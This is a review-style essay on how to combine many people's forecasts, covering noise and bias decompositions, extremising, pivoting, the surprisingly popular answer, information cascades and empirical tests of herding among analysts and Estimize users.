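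Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each comparison used forecasts on 87 to 191 yes-or-no questions about geopolitics, made 30 days before the answer was known. The project gave some participants about an hour of practice in probability or put them into teams. Each year it grouped the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

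| Change | Information | Noise | Bias | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
| Putting trained individuals into teams | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Untrained individuals compared with superforecasters | 0.32 → 0.60 | 1.02 → 0.28 | 0.36 → −0.09 | 0.19 → 0.08 |

Training made people more accurate without giving them any more information. Teams and superforecasters did have more information, but lower noise still accounted for the largest part of their better scores. Satopää and colleagues estimated that, for a typical group, noise accounted for about half of the possible improvement in the Brier score, and bias and missing information for about a quarter each.

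Those shares depend partly on how they are calculated. Removing noise helps more when a forecaster has information that the noise obscures, so the gain from each change depends on which comes first. Satopää and colleagues averaged the gains over every possible order. In one of their examples, one forecaster says 0% or 100% at random and another is always right. The method attributes three quarters of the difference between them to noise, even though the random forecaster also knows nothing. The noise term may also absorb features of the data that the model leaves out. The finding that training left information at 0.34 doesn't depend on how the shares are calculated.

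Satopää and colleagues used the same model to measure the effects of averaging. When they averaged the probabilities of untrained individuals 30 days ahead, the reduction in noise improved the expected Brier score by 0.07, while greater bias and lost information worsened it by 0.02, for a net gain of 0.05. Bias increases because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so errors near either end mostly push the average towards 50%. Information is lost because averaging treats every disagreement as a mistake, including disagreements that reflect separate evidence. Converting the probabilities to an unbounded scale before averaging them, much like averaging log odds, removed most of the extra bias and kept nearly all the information.

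A more elaborate method, which pushed the average away from 50%, helped by combining members' information mostly when the event was close. Weeks earlier, it helped more by correcting bias, probably because members had little separate evidence to combine. Among superforecasters, plain averaging did about as well as any other method except shortly before the event, which suggests that most of their remaining disagreement was noise.

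### Does agreement mean knowledge?

Barron and colleagues' model gives little support for the common view that agreement among experts is a sign that they know the answer and disagreement a sign that nobody does. Dispersion is s/(h + s)², where h is the precision of the information forecasters share and s is the precision of each forecaster's private information. It is zero when nobody has private information, rises as private information improves, and falls again once that information is good enough to bring everyone close to the truth. If h is 1, dispersion is 0.14 both when s is 0.2 and when s is 5, but a typical forecaster's squared error is 0.83 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

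In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1983), Zarnowitz and Lambros compared how much economists' forecasts differed from each other with how uncertain each economist claimed to be. They used answers given between 1968 and 1981 by 80 regular participants in a quarterly American survey, which asked for both a single forecast and the probabilities of a range of outcomes.

About four months before the end of the target year, the economists' disagreement about inflation, measured by the standard deviation of their forecasts, was 0.34 percentage points. The average economist's stated uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation of their own probabilities, was 0.76 points, more than twice as large. For growth in the dollar value of output, the figures were 0.37 and 0.80. The gap was smaller for forecasts made about a year before the end of the target year, and for output growth,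 disagreement exceeded stated uncertainty, at 1.11 points against 0.98.

Zarnowitz and Lambros suggested that economists agree because they use the same data and similar models, and because many would rather be wrong with others than alone. Despite this close agreement, 38 of the 46 average inflation forecasts that Zarnowitz and Lambros examined were too low.

Disagreement might still be useful if it rose and fell with uncertainty, but the evidence for this was mixed. Across two variables and four horizons, the correlation between disagreement and stated uncertainty ranged from −0.29 to 0.76. Only four of the eight correlations were both positive and statistically significant at the 10% level, and each correlation was based on only 10 to 13 years of data.

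Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explained when disagreement and uncertainty should move together. Uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from future shocks that will affect them all, which has the same form as V = D + C. Disagreement is a good guide to changes in uncertainty if the common part, C, stays steady. If everyone learns of a risk of war and nobody knows more about it than anyone else, C can triple while D stays the same. Forecasts that look further ahead leave more time for such shocks, so disagreement tends to miss more of the uncertainty.

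*Why do forecasters disagree?* (Patton and Timmermann, 2010) found that forecasters in macroeconomic surveys disagreed most at long horizons and less at short ones, and that their differences in opinion persisted over time. Forecasters with a common prior should have agreed closely about the distant future, since they could do little more than quote the long-run average. Patton and Timmermann concluded that differences in information could not explain this pattern, and that forecasters had different priors or used different models.

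Economists who disagree about growth three years from now may disagree mainly about what normal growth is. Averaging their forecasts can still help, but anyone who put them into Barron and colleagues' formulas would mistake differences in assumptions for private information. Extremising is also hard to justify, because these forecasters don't share a prior.

*Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries* (Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek, 2009) found that disagreement about real variables, such as output and unemployment, rose by about 40% in recessions. Disagreement about inflation and interest rates fell by about 30% after roughly 1998, and was much lower in countries with independent central banks. Agreement in those countries may well reflect knowledge, since a central bank that reliably aims for stable inflation gives everyone good reason to expect a similar figure. But anyone could get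 that knowledge by looking up the bank's target.

### Spread and error in weather ensembles

Disagreement is a better guide to uncertainty in weather forecasting, because meteorologists produce it on purpose. Nobody can measure the current atmosphere exactly, so a weather centre runs its model many times, often about 50, from slightly different starting conditions. This set of runs is called an ensemble, and the amount by which the runs differ is called its spread. Each run is meant to be one way the weather could turn out. If the ensemble is good, the real weather looks like one more run, and over many days the squared error of the ensemble mean should average (1 + 1/N) times the average variance of the runs, where N is the number of runs.

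An economist reports a best estimate, not a random draw from the possible outcomes, so there is no reason to expect the spread of forecasts in a survey to match the survey's error.

Barron and colleagues' formulas would therefore imply that the runs of an ensemble have private information, although they have none, because they all come from one model and one set of observations, with small random changes. For example, the mean of a perfect ensemble of ten runs with a variance of 1 has a squared error of 1.1. The formulas then give a V of 2 and a ρ of 0.5, which would mean that half of each run's precision comes from private information.

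Even a perfect ensemble's spread is only a rough guide to the error on a particular day. If the ensemble's standard deviation is 2°C, the mean could be almost exactly right or 4°C out. If errors follow a bell curve whose width the ensemble always gets right, and that width varies by about 30% from day to day, the correlation between the spread and the size of the error is only about 0.36. If the width varied enormously, the correlation could approach 0.8 but not exceed it. Meteorologists therefore group many days with a similar spread and compare the groups' average errors.

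Ensembles have often been too narrow, so that the real weather fell outside the range of the runs more often than it should. All the runs share the model's flaws, so changing the starting conditions doesn't reveal them, just as disagreement among analysts doesn't reveal the error in a report they have all read. Weather centres have responded by varying the model as well as the starting conditions. They can also check the spread against a new outcome every day, whereas Zarnowitz and Lambros had at most 13 years of outcomes for each horizon.

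## Can private information be detected on a single open question?

Barron and colleagues' formulas need many past outcomes, so they can't show whether five forecasts of 70% on one open question rest on one piece of evidence or five. One alternative is to apply a correction that worked on earlier questions. Another is to ask the forecasters something besides their forecast, usually what they expect others to forecast.

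### Why the average stays too close to the prior

Kim, Lim and Shaw argued in 2001 that an average gives public information too much weight, because every member's forecast contains it, while each piece of private information appears in only one forecast. Satopää considers this only partly right, and uses an example with two experts to explain why. Suppose their common prior is 0. Evidence that both experts have justifies adding 2, evidence that only the first has justifies adding 4, and evidence that only the second has justifies adding 6. The three pieces are independent, so someone who had them all would forecast 12. The experts forecast 6 and 8, and their mean is 7. It includes all the shared evidence, as it should, but only half of each private piece. With ten experts, the mean would include only a tenth of each private piece.

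A reader who sees only the 6 and the 8 can't separate the pieces. If the three pieces usually matter equally, the best fixed rule is to multiply the mean by 4/3, which gives 9.3. This overweights the shared evidence by a third, but it gives each private piece two thirds of its full weight, compared with half in the plain mean. It reduces the average squared distance from the ideal forecast by a third.

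More generally, evidence moves a calibrated forecaster away from the prior, so the more forecasters know, the more their forecasts vary from question to question. When forecasters sometimes disagree, the average of their forecasts varies less than those of the best-informed member, so it can't reflect everything they know. Satopää proves that any fixed weighted average of calibrated forecasters is underconfident in this sense, and that the median and other rules that stay between the lowest and highest forecasts also lose information in practice.

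Averages do well when people have mostly the same evidence. At a country fair in Plymouth in 1906, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their mean was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the truth. Everyone had looked at the same ox, so most of their disagreement was noise, which averaging removes.

### Extremising

Extremising multiplies the average's distance from the prior. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the precise direction is away from the prior, though in practice people often push a probability towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Suppose events of some kind happen 10% of the time and a crowd's average for one of them is 30%. The members' evidence has raised their forecasts, so if they have separate evidence, the right answer is above 30%, and pushing the average towards 0% would move it the wrong way.

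Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, worked out how much extremising can guarantee. In their example, American growth has averaged 3%, and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for next year. The mean forecast is 1.3%, and multiplying its distance from 3% by 1.5 would move it to 0.5%. They assume that each piece of evidence adds less when combined with more of the others. They measure each rule by its improvement over the prior, as a share of the improvement available to someone with all the evidence. For five forecasters, trusting one at random guarantees 20%, averaging about 34%, and extremising by the right constant about 41%. No rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%.

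Unless additional signals have diminishing returns, no way of combining forecasts is guaranteed to capture any of what the experts know. Suppose two experts each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and the question is whether the two results differ. Each expert says 50% whatever they saw, although together they know the answer. Even with diminishing returns, no single multiplier is right for every group of forecasters. The right multiplier is 1 if five forecasters all saw the same signal, but 5 if each saw one of five independent signals that add up to the outcome.

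Researchers usually choose a multiplier that would have worked on past questions. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, pushing the mean away from 50% made it significantly more accurate. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar took such gains as a sign that forecasters hold different information, rather than just giving noisy versions of the same forecast.

But averages can be underconfident for other reasons. Baron and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that random errors near the ends of the probability scale also pull the mean towards 50%. Suppose three people read a report that justifies a forecast of 95%. One forecasts 95%, and the other two misread the report and forecast 99% and 81%. The mean is 92%, so extremising it to 95% helps, although nobody has private information. The median is already 95%. If extremising improves a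 crowd's median as well as its mean, errors of this kind cannot fully explain the underconfidence.

Forecasters may be too cautious for reasons unrelated to separate evidence. People tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and underestimate the chance of near-certain ones, and averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes. If moving past averages closer to 0% or 100% made them more accurate, those averages were too cautious, and separate evidence is one possible cause.

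The size of the gain also describes past questions in general, not the open one. A forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, objects that the multiplier is an extra number for analysts to choose, so they can easily fit it too closely to old data. If forecasters had separate evidence on last year's elections but all read the same article about this year's, last year's multiplier will make this year's forecast overconfident.

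### Asking what others will say

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed asking each person for their own best estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's. Private information should affect people's guesses about others less than it affects their own estimates, because they know others haven't seen it. The gap between the average estimate and the average guess is therefore a clue to how much private information the crowd has.

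Suppose a crowd estimates next year's sales of a product. Public information points to 100 units, but the true figure will be 150. Each member also has a private signal, and these signals are right on average. Members give their private signal a weight of 0.4 and the public figure a weight of 0.6. A member whose private signal is 150 estimates:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 120

The same member expects the others' private signals to average 120, since that is this member's best estimate of the truth, and so expects the others to estimate:

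0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 120 = 108

In a large crowd, the average estimate is also 120 and the average guess about others is 108. Pivoting moves the average estimate away from the average guess:

pivoted estimate = average estimate + k × (average estimate − average guess about others)

The right k is 1 divided by the average weight that members give to private information. Here k is 2.5, and 120 + 2.5 × 12 is exactly 150. An outsider doesn't know that weight. Palley and Soll's minimal pivot sets k to 1, which gives 132. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes setting k to 2, which gives 144, and proves that 2 is the largest value that never does worse on average than the simple mean in a large crowd of this kind.

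The gap is a weak test for private information. If the average weight on private information is w, the gap is w(1 − w) times the distance between the truth and the public estimate, so it is never more than a quarter of that distance. In a small crowd, a few careless guesses about others can hide it. A gap of zero is also ambiguous, since it can occur when the members have no private information, when they rely only on private information, or when the public estimate happens to be right.

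A large gap can also mislead. If everyone has read the same confidential report and thinks nobody else has, the gap will be large even though the crowd has only one piece of evidence.

Rilling compared the methods on twelve datasets that other researchers had collected, including guesses at the calories in pictured food, grocery prices, the bias of coins, trivia answers and the winners of college basketball games. Both pivots had lower errors than the simple mean on all twelve. The minimal pivot cut the typical error by 29% for coins where each person saw some private flips and some shared ones, by 5% for calories and by less than 2% for basketball games. Luck decides part of every game, which keeps the error of any forecast high. But the games were also the only future events in the data.

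With hindsight, the best k was above 5 in half of the data sets. Rilling takes this to mean that even the neutral pivot corrects too little. Under the model, a k above 5 means that people gave private information less than a fifth of the weight. But people who assume that others think as they do would also produce a small gap and a large k.

Pivoting and extremising work best in different cases. In the coin experiment, people's estimates drifted towards 50%, perhaps because they expected coins to be fair. Palley and Soll found that pivoting helped most for coins whose true chance of heads was near 50% and least for those near 0% or 100%, where extremising should help most.

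### Surprisingly popular answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which it calls the surprisingly popular answer. When people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because the two sides were about equally confident. But those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than people predicted and "no" got more, so the rule picks "no".

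They also showed why an extra question is necessary. They imagined ideal respondents who know the common prior and how people would vote if each answer were true. In the table, two such crowds consider Philadelphia and Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Common prior for "yes" | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting "yes" if "yes" is true | 95% | 67% |
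| Share voting "yes" if "no" is true | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Probability of "yes" according to "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Probability of "yes" according to "no" voters | 17% | 17% |
| Average probability of "yes" | 50% | 50% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes, probabilities and averages, but opposite right answers. Prelec and colleagues prove that, whatever probabilities a crowd of any size reports, any of the possible answers could be true under some prior and some pattern of evidence. No formula for combining the probabilities can show which answer is right, because they don't contain the necessary information. People's predictions of the vote do contain it, and they differ between the two questions.

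Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose, and the market prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors, but it made only 14% fewer on trivia, where most people predicted a nearly even vote. On the 290 items where respondents also gave their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

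The results for art look most like the problem of shared priors in forecasting. Most artworks are cheap, and people who know this put an unfamiliar piece in a low price range. An average professional shown a $100,000 work had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time, because they all relied on the same base rate. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to pick a high price from 50% to about 25%.

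*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2026) extended the idea to questions with any number of answers. Everyone reports probabilities, and a few people also say what they expect the crowd's average probability to be. On a yes/no question, someone who gives "yes" a probability of 67% should expect the crowd's average to be 67% of what it would be if "yes" were true plus 33% of what it would be if "no" were true, so the reports of two people with different probabilities are enough to solve for both averages.

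In the Philadelphia example, people who give "yes" a 67% chance expect the average forecast to be 59.5%, and people who give it a 17% chance expect 52.4%. Together, these expectations imply that the crowd would average 64% if "yes" were true and 50% if "no" were true. The actual average is 50%, so the answer is no. For Columbia, the same calculation gives 50% if "yes" is true and 25% if "no" is true, so an average of 50% means yes.

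The method needs a large crowd, and most members' evidence must be unrelated except through its connection to the truth. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai warn that this assumption would be poor in politics if everyone relied on the same few noisy news sources. In their experiment, people guessed the price ranges of NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership, often for images. The method beat majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule.

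### Subtracting what everybody knows

An analyst can also ask people what they think everyone knows, then remove that shared information. Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002), in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, tried this with Stanford students at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, in five sessions of nine to eleven people. In each round, a computer secretly picked one of ten letters as the true one. It then drew balls, with replacement, from an imaginary urn containing three balls for the true letter and one for each of the other nine. Some draws were shown to only one participant and others to several.

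Seeing one ball makes its letter three times as likely as any other. If ten people see the same ball and an analyst multiplies their probabilities as if the forecasts were independent, the odds for that letter against any other become 3¹⁰, about 59,000 to 1, instead of the correct 3 to 1.

Participants spread 100 tickets over the letters to show how likely they thought each one was, and were paid according to the logarithm of the share they had put on the correct letter. They spread another 100 tickets in a game called "What Do We All Know", which paid more when their tickets closely matched someone else's. The best way to match a stranger was to use only information the stranger had also seen. The analysts then divided each person's probabilities by that person's report of what everyone knew, and multiplied the results together. They also adjusted for each person's attitude to risk, which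 they had measured in an earlier trading game.

The table gives each method's distance from the ideal forecast, which uses every draw that anyone saw. A forecast that gives all ten letters the same chance scores 100%, and lower is better.

| Draws that several people saw | Multiplying the forecasts | Market price | Best participant | Subtracting reported public information | Using the real public draws |
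|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, seen by all | 157% | 64% | 70% | 62% | 21% |
| Two, seen by all | 205% | 69% | 65% | 56% | 18% |
| One, seen by all | 152% | 81% | 62% | 43% | 22% |
| One, seen by half | 60% | 53% | 67% | 50% | 44% |
| One of two different draws | 58% | 52% | 77% | 66% | 31% |

Ignoring the overlap made the combined forecast worse than a forecast made with no information in the first three sessions. Subtracting the public information that participants reported produced a forecast that beat the best participant in all five sessions and the market price in four. But in the last session, where the crowd had two different sets of public draws, this corrected forecast did worse than multiplying the forecasts together. The final column shows how much better the correction would have been if the analysts had known the real public draws and counted them once, so participants' reports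 of what everyone knew were only a rough guide.

The matching game also has a weakness in theory, because if everyone spread their tickets evenly, nobody could gain by being the only one to change. Chen, Fine and Huberman set the payments to reward more informative answers, but this did not rule out that outcome.

### Prior or shared evidence?

When forecasters do have private information, their beliefs about each other's forecasts can reveal the prior. Libgober shows how to calculate the prior for the earlier example of a crowd whose members are at either 75% or 25%. If the prior is 50%, someone at 75% should expect 62.5% of the others to be at 75% too. If the prior is 60%, the same person should expect 77%.

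But the prior that this calculation recovers includes everything the forecasters have in common. Suppose they all say 70% and all expect everyone else to say 70%. Events of this kind may happen 70% of the time, or they may happen 50% of the time and everyone has read the same strong poll. Asking forecasters to predict each other's answers can't separate the two cases, because evidence that everyone has, and knows that everyone has, works like a prior. An outsider has to get the base rate from somewhere else to tell whether the crowd knows more than the base rate.

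Libgober also shows that the method fails if forecasters may start from different priors, because any set of beliefs about others is then possible. Patton and Timmermann's survey results suggest that long-range forecasters often start from different priors.

Each method replaces the missing data with an assumption:

| Method | What has to be true | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Extremising by a past multiplier | Forecasters' evidence overlaps as much now as it did before | Geopolitical tournaments |
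| Pivoting | Everyone has the same public information and can judge how others will use it | Coins, calories, prices, trivia, basketball |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Forecasters share a prior and know how people would vote if each answer were true | Capitals, trivia, skin lesions, art prices |
| Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai's method | Most forecasters' evidence is nearly independent, given the truth | NFT prices |
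| Subtracting public information | People can tell what others know from what only they know | Draws from an urn |

None of these tests involved the distant future. The surprisingly popular rule and its extension also assume that a large enough crowd has the evidence to settle the question. This is reasonable for state capitals, since someone in the crowd will know about Harrisburg, but the evidence that will decide an event in 2060 may not exist yet. Prelec and colleagues suggest changing the question in such cases, for example by asking whether a temperature rise of more than 5% is more likely than not "given current evidence". The rule then gives the crowd's best reading of the current evidence, and that reading could still turn out to be wrong.

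Anyone running a long-range survey could ask respondents what they expect others to forecast, and immediately measure the gap between those guesses and the respondents' own forecasts. But they couldn't check whether a correction based on that gap made the forecast more accurate until the outcome was known.

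## How does herding arise, and how is it detected?

On many platforms, forecasters can read other people's forecasts before giving their own, and using that evidence usually makes their forecasts better. Herding means moving too far towards other people's forecasts, but a crowd can lose most of its information even if nobody does that. Asking people what they expect others to forecast reveals little if a website has already shown them those forecasts.

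### Information cascades

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) explain how herding arises. In their models, people choose one after another. Each person has a private signal and sees the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. An information cascade begins when someone's best choice is the same whatever their own signal is.

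Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", each person's signal is right 70% of the time, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal. The first person answers according to their signal. So does the second, because a conflicting signal only cancels out the first person's. If both say "yes", a third person with a "no" signal has two pieces of evidence for "yes" and one against, which makes "yes" 70% likely. The third person therefore says "yes" whatever their signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from that answer. The fourth person has the same evidence as the third and also says "yes", as does everyone after that. If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

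The two people in each fresh pair are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split otherwise. A split only delays the cascade, so the crowd ends up wrong with probability

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%

The crowd's error rate of about 16% is lower than the 30% rate of one person alone, but it is the same for ten people or a million. On average, only three or four people ever use their own signals. An analyst who could see 100 independent signals and went with the majority would be wrong about once in 64,000 tries. A thousand "yes" answers in a row carry only as much information as two signals, and justify a probability of 84% that "yes" is correct. The crowd's error rate also depends on what undecided people do. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, undecided people toss a coin, so the second person sometimes copies the first, and the crowd is wrong about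 25% of the time.

A little public evidence can break a cascade that rests on only two signals. If the crowd is answering "yes" and everyone learns of one more "no" signal, the next person with a private "no" has balanced evidence and will answer "no". But *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that public evidence can do harm if it arrives before anyone has answered. If a public announcement is right 71% of the time, even the first person will follow it over a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and the crowd will be wrong 29% of the time instead of 16%. The order of speakers matters for the same reason. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from copying senior ones.

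Forecasters who report probabilities are less likely to herd, because a probability reveals more about their signal than a "yes" or "no" does. After two "yes" signals, a third forecaster would say 93% with another "yes" and 70% with a "no", so anyone who knows the set-up can work out the third signal. This requires a fine enough scale. If forecasters could say only 0%, 50% or 100% and wanted a good Brier score, the first would say 50% whatever the signal, because its expected score is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for following the signal, and lower is better. Later forecasters would learn nothing from that report, so they would also say 50%.

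Averaging can waste information even when forecasters report exact probabilities. Suppose five forecasters all get a "yes" signal and report in turn, each making full use of the earlier reports, and that they say 70%, 84%, 93%, 97% and 99%. The last forecast reflects all five signals, but the mean is only 88%, because the first signal affects all five reports and the last signal affects only one. So when forecasters read each other's forecasts, the latest ones deserve more weight.

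### Reputation and prizes

Forecasters may also have incentives not to say what they think. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analysed two such incentives with opposite effects.

In the first case, forecasters want a reputation for good information. Suppose the public estimate of next year's growth is 2%, a forecaster's private signal says 4%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3%. Clients who expect honesty will work out that the signal was 4%, and will judge the forecaster by how close it was to actual growth. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so would look better if clients thought the signal was 3%, which they would infer from a forecast of 2.5%.

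Clients who understand this will stop taking the forecast at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecaster then can't credibly report the exact signal, and describe an outcome in which the forecaster can credibly say only whether it was above or below 2%. Forecasts in this outcome are less precise, but they aren't shifted towards the public estimate. The incentive to look able can also lead forecasters to copy each other. In a 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein, good managers tend to receive similar signals, so a manager can look able by copying the one who chose first.

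In the second case, forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever is closest. Many competitors will be near the public estimate, so a forecaster who wins there must share the prize with more people. Moving a little further from the public estimate than the honest forecast barely reduces the chance of winning but noticeably reduces the number of people to share with. In the growth example, with a very large number of competitors, the forecaster gives the private signal a weight of 0.62 instead of the honest 0.5 and forecasts 3.24% instead of 3%. A reader who knows the rules can undo this exaggeration and recover the signal exactly. Contests therefore make individual forecasts worse but can preserve more information than concern for reputation does.

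In a laboratory experiment that Newswise reported, people who wanted to look well informed misreported 51% of the time when the outcome was more uncertain and 63% of the time when it was less uncertain. This fits the theory that a stronger prior gives people more reason to hide a signal that contradicts it.

### Testing for herding

Agreement alone is poor evidence of herding, because forecasters with little private information also agree. Chen and Jiang (2005) add in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* that distance from the consensus, which researchers had often used to measure boldness, partly measures ability, because better-informed analysts have good reason to move further from it.

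A better test compares forecasts with outcomes. An honest forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low. Suppose other analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and one analyst's evidence justifies a forecast of $1.10. If that analyst herds and says $1.05, actual earnings will be above $1.05 more than half the time, so the forecast will usually lie between the consensus and the outcome. If the analyst exaggerates and says $1.15, earnings will be below $1.15 more than half the time.

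Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) turned this into a statistic in *Who herds?*. They take the share of above-consensus forecasts that prove too high and the share of below-consensus forecasts that prove too low, and average the two. Honest forecasters should get about 50%, herders less and exaggerators more. Averaging protects the test from shocks that affect everyone. An unexpected boom might reduce the first share to 40%, but would raise the second to about 60%. The test also allows for analysts with overlapping information. They found no herding in analysts' earnings forecasts, which instead tended to overshoot the outcome in the direction away from the consensus. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2009) found the same in Germany in *Do German security analysts herd?*.

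Chen and Jiang also estimated how much analysts overshoot. They regressed each analyst's forecast error on the gap between the forecast and the consensus. If h is the weight that the analyst's private information deserves and k is the weight the analyst gives it, then:

slope = 1 − h/k

The slope is zero for an honest forecaster, negative for a herder and 0.5 for someone who gives private information twice the weight it deserves. Chen and Jiang studied 1.37 million forecasts from 1985 to 2001 and found that analysts gave private information too much weight on average, mostly when they were more optimistic than the consensus. When they were more pessimistic, they overweighted it less and sometimes underweighted it. Analysts also came closer to the right weights just before earnings announcements, when clients are likely to remember mistakes. Chen and Jiang took this as a sign that incentives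 matter more than overconfidence.

Economists seem to exaggerate too. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2013), Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen studied forecasts of American growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, when the weight should have been about 0.13.

Noise can look like exaggeration in these tests, because an analyst who misreads a public report will also tend to overshoot. Marinovic and colleagues note that overconfidence would fit their results too, and that differences in forecasters' priors could make exaggeration look larger than it is.

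The tests can also fail to detect lost information. If reputation leads forecasters to reveal only the direction of their signals, their errors are unrelated to their forecasts, and the regression detects no problem. The tests apply only to individual forecasts, because an average of honest forecasts stays too close to the prior, as in Satopää's example of two experts. Outcomes will therefore tend to fall farther from the prior than the average does, even if nobody has herded.

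### Where researchers do find herding

Other studies have found herding among share analysts. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices moved more when an analyst's new buy or sell recommendation was further from the consensus. This suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and treat dissent as more informative. Reveley, Shanaev and colleagues, in *Analyst herding*, found herding in British analysts' target prices between 2008 and 2020.

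The contrast with earnings forecasts may come partly from what analysts are predicting. A recommendation has only a few possible values, and cascades form most easily when there are few options. Earnings forecasts are exact numbers, and companies soon publish their actual earnings. Marinovic and colleagues also cite work that finds more herding at longer horizons and among less experienced analysts.

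But the type of forecast can't explain every disagreement. *Do Financial Analysts Herd* finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd in earnings forecasts. It tests whether forecasts become less spread out as more analysts cover a company, which the underlying theory predicts if analysts want to match each other. This test is less direct than the overshoot test because it doesn't compare forecasts with outcomes. Findings on economic forecasters are also divided, according to the econometrician Clements.

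### Experiments that hide the crowd

Records of past forecasts can't show what people would have said if they hadn't seen other forecasts. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of seeing others' estimates in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border, five times in a row. Between rounds, some students saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw all the estimates, and some saw none. Those who saw other estimates converged and became more confident, but the crowd's average did not become clearly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, which made the range a less reliable guide to it.

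Farrell replied in the same journal that individual students' estimates had become more accurate, and Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues answered that this could occur alongside "collective tunnel vision". Both claims can be true, because the squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. When people converge, both of these quantities can fall, and the mean becomes less accurate if the variance falls more.

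Suppose the truth is 10 and three people independently forecast 6, 8 and 13. Their mean is 9, and their average squared error is 9.7. If the second and third people see the first forecast and move halfway towards it, to 7 and 9.5, the individual forecasts improve on average, and their average squared error falls to 8.4. But the mean falls to 7.5, and its squared error rises from 1 to 6.25. The forecasters' errors are now more correlated, which reduces the effective number of forecasters.

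The effect on the mean depends on who moves. If everyone sees the average and moves the same fraction of the way towards it, the mean doesn't change. If the least accurate people move most, the mean improves. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found this improvement when everyone in a group had equal influence. When one central person had most of the influence, the result depended on whether that person was right. According to *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, earlier experiments in which people revised their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers had mixed results.

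The best test on real forecasts comes from Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Until November 2015, users could see the site's current average before forecasting. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's logs to see who had looked. They estimate that users gave their private information about 1.7 times the weight it deserved if they had not looked, and about 1.2 times if they had. Those who had looked were therefore more accurate individually, and they weren't herding in the strict sense because they still gave private information too much weight. But for 59% of the earnings announcements, the average forecast of those who had not looked was more accurate than the average of those who had.

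Perhaps users looked only when they had little information of their own. To test this, Da and Huang worked with the site in 2015 to hide other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users. They matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see the others' forecasts. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate for 62 of 103 announcements. By a simple sign test, the blind average would win at least that often by luck about 2% of the time, although Da and Huang report a much smaller figure.

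In a pilot covering 13 companies, users first made forecasts without seeing the crowd's, then saw the full page and could revise. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies and less accurate for two. But the ten gains and the two losses each total about 3.2 cents a share, and almost all of the losses came from Gilead Sciences. The experiments therefore give stronger support for hiding the crowd's forecast if we count companies than if we add up the gains and losses.

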